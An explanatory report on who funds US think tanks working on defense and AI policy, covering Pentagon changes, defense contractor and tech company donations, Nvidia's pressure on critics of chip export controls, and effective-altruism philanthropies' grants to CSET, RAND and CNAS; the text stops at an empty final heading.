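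Pentagon press secretary Kingsley Wilson said officials would no longer attend events held by "'America last' organizations that promote globalism", according to Military.com's *Pentagon Wants to Ban Officials from Participating in Forums Deemed Anti-Trump* (2025). A better reason for officials to keep some distance is that foreign governments and defense contractors often fund such events and use them to reach officials. But the Pentagon announced that it would vet hosts for their values and did not mention their funders.

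The suspension caused confusion inside the department, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025). It also threatened to make think tanks less attractive to companies, which sponsor events and buy memberships partly to meet officials. In February 2026, Hegseth further reduced researchers' contact with the officials they hope to advise by cancelling military fellowships at several think tanks.

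Hegseth made some of his deepest cuts at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether new weapons work. In May 2025 he ordered it to shrink from 126 civilian positions to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. By that September the office had recovered to 45 positions. Over the same fiscal year the number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173, although some were dropped because testing had ended or they had been cancelled. GAO published these findings on 30 June 2026, and Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarized them. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case of this happening.

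Contractors for the testing office, which is not a think tank, learned how quickly a defense secretary can cut off outside help. A federally funded research center's multi-year agreement should make a sudden cutoff harder.

RAND's accounts show no comparable cut. Its revenue from contracts and grants was about $426 million in fiscal year 2025, almost the same as the year before. Federal agencies provided 92% of the American part of that money, up from 89%. Revenue from ordinary contracts fell from about $353 million to $335 million, while revenue from grants rose. These figures stop in September 2025 and would miss later cuts, but RAND wrote in the accounts, which it completed in April 2026, that it anticipated no significant contract terminations.

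## Defense contractors

Defense contractors give think tanks much less than federal agencies do, but they sell weapons and software, and their main customer reads what think tanks write. The Quincy Institute counted at least $34.7 million from large Pentagon contractors to 50 leading American think tanks between 2019 and 2023. In 2024 contractors gave about $7 million, roughly the same yearly rate, although the institute was by then counting 75 think tanks. Northrop Grumman, which makes bombers and drones, gave the most that year, at over $1.1 million, according to the institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs federal research centers, gave $710,000. The Swedish arms maker Saab and Lockheed Martin gave about $500,000 each.

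These donations are tiny sums for the companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that nine AI firms alone had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, and all the contractors' gifts in 2024 equal about 0.1% of that. A donation could therefore pay for itself by very slightly improving a company's chance of winning one large contract.

### What a contractor gets

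Think tanks mostly sell companies time with experts and officials. In the Atlantic Council's *Shaping the Future Together* (2019), a brochure for companies, a "strategic partnership" cost $250,000 or more. For $25,000 to $100,000 or more, a company could support a program working on "issues critical to your business." The council's *Corporate partnerships* page no longer gives prices, but members can still expect private dinners, expert briefings, a relationship manager and recognition as a "corporate thought leader." For $5,000 to $30,000, people in the aerospace and defense business can become affiliates of an Atlantic Council project on the industry and attend four invitation-only dinners.

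Some funders also do research with the think tank. MITRE, which gave the Atlantic Council at least $1 million in 2025, announced a partnership in which the two would study how to strengthen NATO's eastern flank and hold roundtables with defense experts. Because MITRE would help produce the findings, they would not be independent of it.

Northrop Grumman gave CNAS at least $500,000 in the year to September 2023, according to CNAS's published donor list, four times the minimum for nominating an executive to its Board of Advisors. CSIS runs invitation-only groups for business leaders, and some of the groups include former senior officials, according to its *Membership Groups and Special Events*. Companies pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Corporate Membership*, which includes briefings by its fellows.

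Money listed under a contractor's name on a think tank's donor list can also come from the Pentagon. CNAS's list includes payments from the US military's European Command through the contractors Huntington Ingalls and Alion. The Intercept (2021) reported that CSIS had received part of a $769 million Pentagon contract as one of Alion's subcontractors. Jack Poulson, whose watchdog group Tech Inquiry found the contract, said such arrangements blur the line between think tanks and intelligence contractors.

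### How much of each budget

The Atlantic Council, CNAS and CSIS together received 60% of the contractor money that the Quincy Institute counted for 2019 to 2023.

| Think tank | From contractors, 2019–2023 | Contractors' estimated share of one year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | $10.2 million | 7% (2025) |
| CNAS | $6.6 million | 12% (year to September 2023) |
| CSIS | $4.1 million | 3% (latest corporate list, against 2023 spending) |

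Donor lists give ranges, so these estimates count every gift at the bottom of its range. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) adds up to about $52 million, of which just under $4 million came from arms makers, military technology firms and MITRE. CNAS's list adds up to $8.7 million, including $1 million from contractors, half of it from Northrop Grumman. Contractors listed in CSIS's *Corporations* gave at least $1.8 million. InfluenceWatch's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* lists CSIS's 2023 spending as $55.9 million. The top range on each donor list has no upper limit, so contractors' true shares of funding could differ by several percentage points.

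None of the three would close if contractors stopped giving. But contractors usually care about a think tank's work on weapons, not on Latin America or energy, so some defense programs may depend on contractor money far more than the whole organization does.

### Palantir, Anduril and the older companies

Two newer companies, Palantir and Anduril, lead the growth in Pentagon AI contracts, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Palantir sells data analysis software, and Anduril makes autonomous systems such as drones. Both give think tanks much less than the older contractors do. The Think Tank Funding Tracker's *All Donors* lists minimum totals since 2019 of $7.3 million for Northrop Grumman, $3.4 million for Lockheed Martin, $2.4 million for RTX (formerly Raytheon), about $1 million for Palantir and $50,000 for Anduril.

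Palantir gave the Atlantic Council between $50,000 and $99,999 in 2025. It is also a major partner of the Reagan Institute, along with Lockheed Martin, Boeing and RTX, according to the institute's *Our Supporters*. The Palantir Foundation contributes to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), which studies military strategy and spending. Neither the Reagan Institute nor CSBA publishes the amount next to the name. Anduril does not appear on the Atlantic Council's 2025 list, CSIS's corporate list or CNAS's list for 2022–23.

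These totals exclude any gifts to think tanks that don't name their donors, and any personal gifts from founders and investors. Companies can also take part in a think tank's work without being large donors, as some have on the Atlantic Council's commissions.

### A commission and its sponsors

In March 2025 the Atlantic Council published *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare Final Report* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025). Software-defined warfare is the idea that armed forces should build their weapons and operations around software they can update quickly. The report makes nine recommendations, several of which would bring more business to the kinds of companies that sponsored the work.

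| Recommendation to the Pentagon | Sponsors in that line of business |
|---|---|
| Buy commercial software by default, and justify any custom-built software | Primer AI, Accrete, Second Front Systems and others |
| Invest in AI-ready data and shared platforms for building AI | Scale AI, Domino Data Lab |
| Modernize simulation and digital testing | CAE, Edge Case Research |
| Let programs pay for software from any of the main types of budget | Most of the sponsors |

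The commission had 20 sponsors, all companies, including Lockheed Martin, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, the German military AI firm Helsing, and Saronic, which makes autonomous boats. It also had 21 "industry commissioners," one from each sponsor and one who ran a firm that starts new companies. McNamara and colleagues do not say whether sponsorship came with a seat on the commission.

They state that the analysis is theirs alone and that the commissioners took part in a personal capacity. However, the three co-chairs wrote in the foreword that the commission itself had "identified clear, actionable, and meaningful recommendations." Companies that paid for the project therefore had at least some part in discussing what the Pentagon should buy.

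The recommendations don't all favor the sponsors equally. The report urges the Pentagon to use open interfaces, so that equipment from different makers works together, and not to accept proprietary software by default. That would help new firms, but an established company like Lockheed Martin could lose some of the advantage of selling closed systems. McNamara and colleagues also had public reasons for their advice. They interviewed more than 70 people, including Pentagon officials and congressional staff, and the law already required the Pentagon to give priority to commercial products. On 6 March, about three weeks before the commission reported, Hegseth issued a memo on buying software, according to the Atlantic Council.

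The commission also had links to industry through the people who worked on it. McNamara was a vice president at Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, and Peter Modigliani was a senior adviser at Govini, a defense software company. Tate Nurkin was a partner at One Defense, which helps bring commercial technologies into the defense industry. Its founder, Stephen Rodriguez, directed the commission and sat on the boards of 14 startups. Two of these, Applied Intuition and Ursa Major, each gave the Atlantic Council at least $50,000 in 2025. Christine Fox, a co-chair and former acting deputy defense secretary, served on a governance or advisory board at Palantir. The report lists Trae Stephens, a member of the commission, only as a partner in the venture capital firm Founders Fund, but he also co-founded Anduril, which was not a sponsor.

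The report prints the authors' and leaders' biographies, so readers can find most of these ties. But to help the Pentagon hire software experts, McNamara and colleagues want it to revise its conflict-of-interest rules so that talented people can move more easily between it and companies, though they say the rules must still prevent unfair advantages.

Many advisers serve on more than one body. The Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption Final Report* (2024) lists industry commissioners from Palantir, Booz Allen and Accrete AI, and those from Booz Allen and Accrete AI also served on the software commission. Its other members included Robert Work of CNAS, a former deputy defense secretary, and a partner in a venture capital firm. Lockheed Martin's chief executive, James Taiclet, was on the software commission and on the board of the Council on Foreign Relations.

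Congress created the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, whose 2024 report called for a larger Pentagon budget. Some commission members had ties to think tanks and to the contractors that fund them, according to *Who's Funding DC's Pro-War Think Tanks*, a 2025 UnHerd essay by a Quincy Institute employee that the institute has republished. The essay argues that contractor money helps explain why so many experts call AI the future of the battlefield and say that the United States must beat China at it.

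Hudson Institute, which has received at least $2.6 million from contractors since 2019, provides an example of better disclosure. Its senior fellow Bryan Clark testified to a House committee in 2023 about Replicator, a Pentagon program to field swarms of autonomous drones. His disclosure form listed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. All three had a stake in the subject, and the form allowed the committee to take their funding into account.

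### CSIS and the Golden Dome

*Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in the Quincy Institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft, presents CSIS's support for the Golden Dome as an example of a think tank promoting weapons that benefit its donors. The Golden Dome is a planned missile shield for the United States that would partly rely on interceptors in space. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, and Congress has identified close to $24 billion for it.

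According to an October 2025 CSIS brief quoted in the article, the Golden Dome missile shield would give the United States "a valuable security edge." The article also quotes Tom Karako, director of CSIS's Missile Defense Project, who called the shield "absolutely overdue." Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, General Atomics, General Dynamics and RTX are eligible for Golden Dome contracts, and each gave CSIS at least $250,000 in the year the article appeared.

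That overlap proves little by itself, because the Missile Defense Agency has declared thousands of companies eligible, so almost any large contractor that gives to a think tank would appear on both lists. The article also contains no evidence that a donor asked for the brief or saw a draft.

Responsible Statecraft did not include a reply from CSIS. CSIS's *Financial Information* responds to such concerns in general terms, saying that the center publishes its donors every year and names the funders of specific projects on its publication and event pages. CSIS's *Our Donors* combines project funding with unrestricted and endowment gifts, so the list alone does not show whether the five companies paid for missile defense work.

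Karako (2025), in *Golden Dome*, called the shield "strategically necessary and long overdue" but warned that the Pentagon would never build it unless officials started explaining it. CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* likewise argues that the case for the shield is strong but the administration has barely made it. Contractors would have no reason to object to these criticisms, which concern how the government promotes the program.

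CSIS has also discussed the main objection to the shield. *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025), the transcript of a public CSIS event, opens with the question of whether the shield is destabilizing, as Russia and China claim. But everyone on the panel for *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), a CSIS discussion of the program's merits and feasibility, was affiliated with CSIS. Kari Bingen of CSIS hosted Karako and two retired officials who had worked on homeland or missile defense, both of them CSIS advisers.

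Other think tanks have reached similar conclusions. In *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, written for the Atlantic Council, Obering (2026) argued that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s. The Council takes money from four of the five companies in the CSIS case. The Heritage Foundation told the Quincy Institute that it had decided to refuse defense industry money, yet it also argued for defending against Russian and Chinese missiles in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*. This suggests that analysts can support missile defense without contractors' money, though the comparison is imperfect because Heritage took such money in the past and doesn't publish its corporate donors.

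### The think tanks' defense

The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires every donor to let the think tank control content and conclusions, as does the policy at CNAS. The Atlantic Council puts this condition in an acceptance letter for any gift of $250 or more. CNAS also takes no institutional positions, so its analysts may disagree with one another in print.

Think tanks also argue that their donors and analysts agreed before any donations were made. The Atlantic Council has found that its partners come to it largely because they already support its mission. The careers of some commissioners support this argument. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general on the software commission, had earlier run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he was promoting military AI before any sponsor of the commission paid for advice about it. Many people who work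 on defense at think tanks have served in the military or the Pentagon, and they probably want strong armed forces.

The Quincy Institute accepts much of this. It notes that donors may look for people who already agree with them, and that none of its data imply that money caused anyone's views. It isn't neutral either, because its stated aim is to expose the dangers of an "overly militarized American foreign policy."

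Critics' charges also vary in strength. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanks are helping DOD dodge the DOGE* criticized analysts at the Atlantic Council and the American Enterprise Institute for warning that cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) could badly weaken the military. The Pentagon's first round of cuts came to only $80 million, about 0.009% of its budget. The warnings look exaggerated next to that figure, but analysts who sincerely feared deeper cuts could have made the same mistake without any donor influence.

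Contractors still affect what think tanks work on, because some projects happen only if contractors pay. Twenty companies paid for a commission on how the Pentagon could buy more commercial software. A think tank would probably struggle to find as many sponsors for a commission on which AI systems the Pentagon should cancel.

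## Technology companies and their founders

Technology companies want both contracts and favorable policies from Washington. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing to the Pentagon and build AI that Congress may regulate. Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading AI models, needs the government's permission to sell its best products in China. Some people who made fortunes in the industry also personally fund policy research, and one of them, Eric Schmidt, founded a think tank to do such research.

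### What the companies give

The table shows what six companies gave five leading think tanks, in thousands of dollars, according to donor lists such as Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026). A dash means the company is not on that think tank's list.

| Company | Atlantic Council, 2025 | Brookings, year to June 2025 | CSIS, undated | CNAS, year to September 2023 | CSET, years not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
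| Amazon | 600–1,250 | 500–1,000 | 250 or more | 100–250 | – |
| Google | 250–500 | – | 100–250 | 250–500 | 1,015–10,200 |
| Microsoft | 100–250 | 100–250 | 100–250 | 100–250 | 15–200 |
| Meta | 100–250 | 250–500 | 50–100 | 100–250 | – |
| Nvidia | 50–100 | – | 50–100 | – | 2.5–15 |
| Palantir | 50–100 | – | – | – | – |

Amazon's figure at the Atlantic Council and Google's at CSET each combine two entries. All of Google's money for CNAS and most of its money for CSET came through its philanthropic arm, Google.org. Google gave Brookings nothing in the year to June 2025, and it could not have given anonymously, because Brookings does not let companies do so. In the next six months, Google.org and Amazon each gave between $500,000 and $1 million, according to Brookings (2026).

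These gifts are a small part of the think tanks' budgets. If every gift was at the bottom of its range, the six companies supplied about 2% of the money on the Atlantic Council's list and 6% at CNAS. At CSIS, their gifts equaled about 1% of its 2023 spending. Defense contractors' shares were roughly two to three times as large.

Some think tanks name their corporate donors but not how much each gave. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which works on technology policy, names donors of more than $10,000. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

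The Ronald Reagan Institute doesn't publish how much it receives from its major partners, which include Palantir and Microsoft. But the institute belongs to a presidential library foundation, and companies that lobby Congress must report what they pay such foundations. Palantir's filing with the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists a $50,000 payment in December 2025. Meta gave the foundation $75,000 that year, according to NOTUS. *Palantir Gives Millions to Reagan Library as Its Defense Contracts Skyrocket* (Moore, 2025) put Palantir's gifts at more than $5 million since 2023. That is about five times what the Think Tank Funding Tracker has recorded from Palantir to all think tanks since 2019. Some of the money may have paid for the library rather than policy work.

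Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on any of the five lists in the table. However, CSET received between $200,000 and $500,000 from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which the two companies created in 2023 with Google, Microsoft and several philanthropies. Money from OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have reached CSET through the fund.

OpenAI has also begun to fund think tanks directly. In August 2026 it awarded 14 projects a total of $1 million in cash, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026). The cash comes to an average of about $71,000 per project, but Chalfant did not report the individual amounts. The recipients include the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the center-left Progressive Policy Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks.

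OpenAI chose the projects from proposals it had requested on the economic and social effects of AI. The American Enterprise Institute will study how AI disrupts work, jointly with the liberal Urban Institute, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design a new system of benefits. OpenAI funded groups with widely differing politics, but it chose the subject, which was how to adapt to AI and share its gains. A researcher who wanted to ask whether OpenAI should build more powerful models would have had little reason to apply.

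### Eric Schmidt's think tank

Schmidt both funds and chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), whereas a company that gives to CSIS or Brookings is one of many donors to an organization that someone else runs. SCSP began as a private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person, family or company, while a public charity such as CNAS normally has to show broader support. Schmidt could therefore keep SCSP going without persuading any other donor that its work was useful.

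SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had also chaired. SCSP opened in October 2021, the month the commission closed, and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became SCSP's chief executive.

SCSP also kept the commission's message. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. It urged Congress to double federal spending on civilian AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. SCSP has since argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, chips and other technologies that it expects to determine which country is stronger.

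Critics object that Schmidt invests in the industry that would receive much of this money. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, without disclosing them publicly. His spokesperson replied that he had complied with the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. Congress had designed the commission to include people from industry, and Schmidt's fellow members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

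The spokesperson addressed whether Schmidt broke the rules, but the rules allowed a conflict of interest. An investor in dozens of AI companies gains from almost any increase in federal AI spending, even if he never thinks about his shares when he recommends it. Schmidt has the same conflict at SCSP, where he needs no federal appointment.

Other evidence suggests that Schmidt's policy views don't simply serve his investments. Many officials who own no AI companies share his worries about China, and he has not always urged the United States to race. In 2025 he wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They argued against a crash government program to build AI far more capable than people, partly because China might sabotage it. An investor who cared only about federal money for AI would be unlikely to make that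 argument.

Schmidt and other founders also give to think tanks that they don't run. Schmidt Sciences, one of Schmidt's philanthropies, and Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropic organization each gave CSET between $15,000 and $200,000. Elon Musk's foundation gave it between $1 million and $10 million. CSET lists 30 donors and doesn't let them set its agenda, so Schmidt has much less control there than at SCSP.

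The Information's *The Most Important Think Tanks for Tech to Know* describes a new wave of think tanks, many of which have direct ties to technology companies through their funding and board members. They work on AI development, government spending and energy, all of which affect the technology industry's profits.

### Anthropic against Nvidia

Technology companies disagree about chip export controls, so knowing that a think tank takes technology money is not enough to predict its position on them. Anthropic publicly supported the Diffusion Framework, a Biden administration plan to limit exports of advanced AI chips to much of the world, arguing that America's lead in AI depended on its lead in computing power. Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company,"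 according to Fortune. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025.

Each company's position suits its business. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, who would have fewer chips under tighter controls. Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion from a year of AI chip sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican senators in December 2025 and argued that restrictions had not slowed Chinese progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

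Other technology companies have their own interests. Around that time, Congress was considering a rule that would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before Chinese ones. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips for their data centers, could have benefited from the rule. Nvidia attacked the proposal as the work of AI "doomers."

The companies spend far more on lobbying about chips than they visibly give to think tanks. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and export controls were among its main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $90,000 in 2022, and went from four lobbyists to 34. Its gifts to the Atlantic Council, CSIS and CSET in the table total less than $215,000. AI companies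 and their leaders spent even more on elections, giving over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

ITIF takes money from both Anthropic and Nvidia, which disagree on chip controls, so it can't fully please both on that issue. This might free its analysts to say what they think, or it might tempt managers to avoid the subject.

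At least one CSET analyst has publicly taken a position that a donor, Nvidia, opposes. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of the Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids to supply organizations that Washington has blacklisted for their ties to China's military. The records did not show that every deal involved Nvidia products. Sam Bresnick, a CSET research fellow, told The Wire China that the United States could do more to limit the flow of these technologies into China. Nvidia responded that its partners don't necessarily receive products from it, and that China has enough domestic chips for every military use. But Nvidia gave CSET less than $15,000, so the case is weak evidence of how an analyst would treat a donor that the center depends on.

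### Pressure without a donation

A company can also affect researchers it has never paid. In 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, collected accounts of fear among think tank researchers and policy experts whose work went against Nvidia's interests. They had heard rumors of attempts to get critics fired and of hostile articles in the press. Adler also heard that major AI companies disagreed with Nvidia's policy positions but kept quiet because Nvidia could damage their business. He said he had found no proof of wrongdoing, but that a pattern of fear affected the debate whether or not it was justified.

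If Adler is right, a think tank's staff might censor themselves even if it refused all of Nvidia's money. Donor lists would not reveal the problem, and a policy on editorial control would not fix it. Diverse funding would help only a little. A think tank with many donors could more easily ignore a complaint from Nvidia, but some of those donors may depend on Nvidia for chips.

The evidence is weak, though. False rumors can still frighten people, and people who want tighter chip controls may be more willing than others to believe them. Not every AI company kept quiet, either. Anthropic argued with Nvidia in public, but it may have had less to fear because it also trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon.

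Later reporting supports part of what Adler heard, but it concerns government officials. In CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, a former Commerce Department official, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, often raised his voice with staff and tried to intimidate them. The former official said that in a meeting during the Biden administration, a senior staff member asked about the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips, and Teter called the staff member "un-American" for questioning a company that exported American technology.

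Nvidia replied that Teter speaks frankly but respectfully about matters important to the company. Its spokesperson added that Nvidia works across the industry to comply with changing export rules.

Huang has publicly attacked supporters of tighter controls. In 2025 he called the term "China hawk" a "badge of shame," according to the Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington's China Hawks*. The article also says that some Commerce Department staff were forced out for advocating greater restrictions, though it does not say that Nvidia was involved. Still, an analyst who hoped to work at the department could reasonably conclude that arguing for tighter controls was risky.

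Some researchers criticize the industry under their own names. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told CBS that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, had been "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls." Bresnick also spoke on the record. Fear has therefore not silenced the whole field, but these examples don't show how many other researchers decided against publishing similar criticism.

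### Jensen Huang's resignation and the hearings

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of several affairs. One was with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer that investigators suspect of diverting restricted chips to China. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and does not believe the relationship compromised national security. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has publicly proved that she worked for Chinese intelligence.

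Huang had previously denied that chips were being diverted to China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, he acknowledged that computers containing restricted Nvidia chips were being smuggled there, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them. For policy researchers, his acknowledgement is the most important result so far, because it showed that analysts who had contradicted one of the world's most valuable companies were right that smuggling was happening.

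Supporters of tighter controls have gained strength. The Hindustan Times reports that the administration has issued a rule making it harder for Chinese companies to use computing power in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore. Researchers who had stayed quiet because they feared Nvidia may now find it safer to publish.

CBS also reported that Teter, a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. A former official of the association said that Nvidia had come to dominate the group and had overruled statements recognizing national security concerns. The association did not respond to CBS.

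The association also gave between $50,000 and $100,000 to CSIS, an amount in the same range to CNAS in the year to September 2023, and an unpublished amount above $10,000 to ITIF. If the former official is right, Nvidia may have had some say over donations that appear under the association's name. CNAS's donor list, for example, includes the association but not Nvidia.

No payment from Nvidia to a think tank has emerged in the scandal, beyond the gifts that think tanks disclose themselves. CBS did not report one, and lawmakers have concentrated on smuggling, Alice Huang and the company's dealings with Trump. They asked about a reported $25 million donation to the White House ballroom, which Huang said the White House had requested. The reported donation is more than 100 times the maximum Nvidia could have given the Atlantic Council, CSIS and CSET combined.

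More evidence may come from Congress. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to give the Senate committee a transcribed interview on 17 December, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee plans to question him in the new year, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026). The committees could also ask Nvidia for its correspondence about think tanks and individual researchers, which would test Adler's accounts much better than more anonymous interviews would. Some of the record may be gone, however. Huang testified that he had regularly deleted his messages on messaging apps, and promised to keep them from now on.

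## Philanthropies linked to effective altruism

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided more publicly known funding for think tank research on AI than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta combined. They worry that advanced AI could cause catastrophes. Critics accuse them of steering Washington's attention toward distant dangers, and some suspect a commercial motive because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

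The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a separate grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. The grantmaker was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped them give over $4 billion. It favors large problems that other donors neglect and where progress is possible. It has funded work on AI risk since 2015, and its other causes include malaria, lead poisoning and farm animals.

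The new name is part of a plan to attract more donors. The grantmaker directed over $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. Donors can now pay into a shared fund for each cause, which may make it harder for outsiders to tell whose money paid for a future grant.

Smaller funders with similar concerns also support security think tanks. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $1 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025, according to *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* in Longterm Wiki, an unofficial database. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly entrepreneurs, gave CNAS $156,770 to study how the government could better detect and respond to threats from advanced AI, according to its *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*. Longview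 Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and Open Philanthropy paid some of its early running costs. A think tank with grants from several of these funders therefore has less diverse support than its donor list suggests.

### The founding of CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch CSET. This was a large grant for Open Philanthropy at the time. Luke Muehlhauser, who later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, investigated the proposal.

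Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the decision to fund the center. The funder expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI and wanted officials to have good advice. It also thought that security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing superiority alone could make accidents and arms races much more likely.

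The funder also had doubts. It said the risks were so poorly understood that useful advice might not yet be possible. It also said CSET might provoke regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security, which it thought could do harm. This fits poorly with the later charge that the same funder had wanted strict rules for AI all along, although its views may have changed by 2023.

Open Philanthropy based much of its case for the grant on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. It admired his government experience and believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. If he left, it wrote, "we would need to reconsider our support." Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

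Open Philanthropy therefore did not need to direct CSET's research to get a center that shared its concerns. This selection effect was openly acknowledged. But Open Philanthropy kept supporting CSET after Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021, and recommended another $38.9 million that August.

### Grants to CSET, RAND and CNAS

After working at the White House, Matheny became RAND's chief executive, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND at least $39.5 million in 2023 and 2024 to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy cited his past work at CSET and in government when it explained one of these gifts, of $2.5 million. The table lists the main grants to the three think tanks.

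| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launching the center |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | CNAS | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's work on AI and security |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $38.9 million over three years | General support |
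| July 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CNAS | $5.1 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND | $5.5 million | Training program and research fund |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND | $10.5 million | Several programs, including research on China |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | RAND | $7.5 million in two gifts | Technology policy training, research and other programs |
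| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| June 2025 | Good Ventures | CNAS | $8.3 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | RAND | About $1 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |

CSET depends on this money the most. Its three grants total $101.9 million, or about $18 million a year from the start of 2019 to August 2024. In October 2024, the Hewlett Foundation gave it $275,000 for one year (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*), about 1.5% of that yearly figure.

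RAND depends much less on Open Philanthropy, whose gifts averaged about $20 million a year in 2023 and 2024. That equals 4% of RAND's revenue in fiscal year 2025 and about a fifth of the contributions and foundation grants it received that year. Since these gifts mostly paid for work on AI and other emerging technologies, RAND's AI researchers probably rely on them far more than its health care or Army logistics analysts do.

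RAND also gets philanthropic money for AI from outside effective altruism. The Audacious Project, through which donors jointly fund large projects, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), leaving about $21 million for the rest of the project.

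The 2022 grant to CNAS averaged $1.7 million a year. That was at most a fifth of the money on CNAS's donor list for the year to September 2023, compared with about 12% from defense contractors. The 2025 grant averages $2.8 million a year, almost a third of that earlier total, though CNAS may have grown since then. So the funder, which sells nothing to the Pentagon, may now be CNAS's most important source of money for AI research.

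Open Philanthropy has also supported smaller think tanks, such as the Institute for Progress, which works on innovation policy. Open Philanthropy reports a $240,597 grant to the Institute for Security and Technology for its project on AI chip export controls. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has kept funding this kind of work. Its latest open call for AI governance proposals closed on 25 January 2026 and offered general support to established organizations, according to the grants database Granted AI.

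### How a grant works

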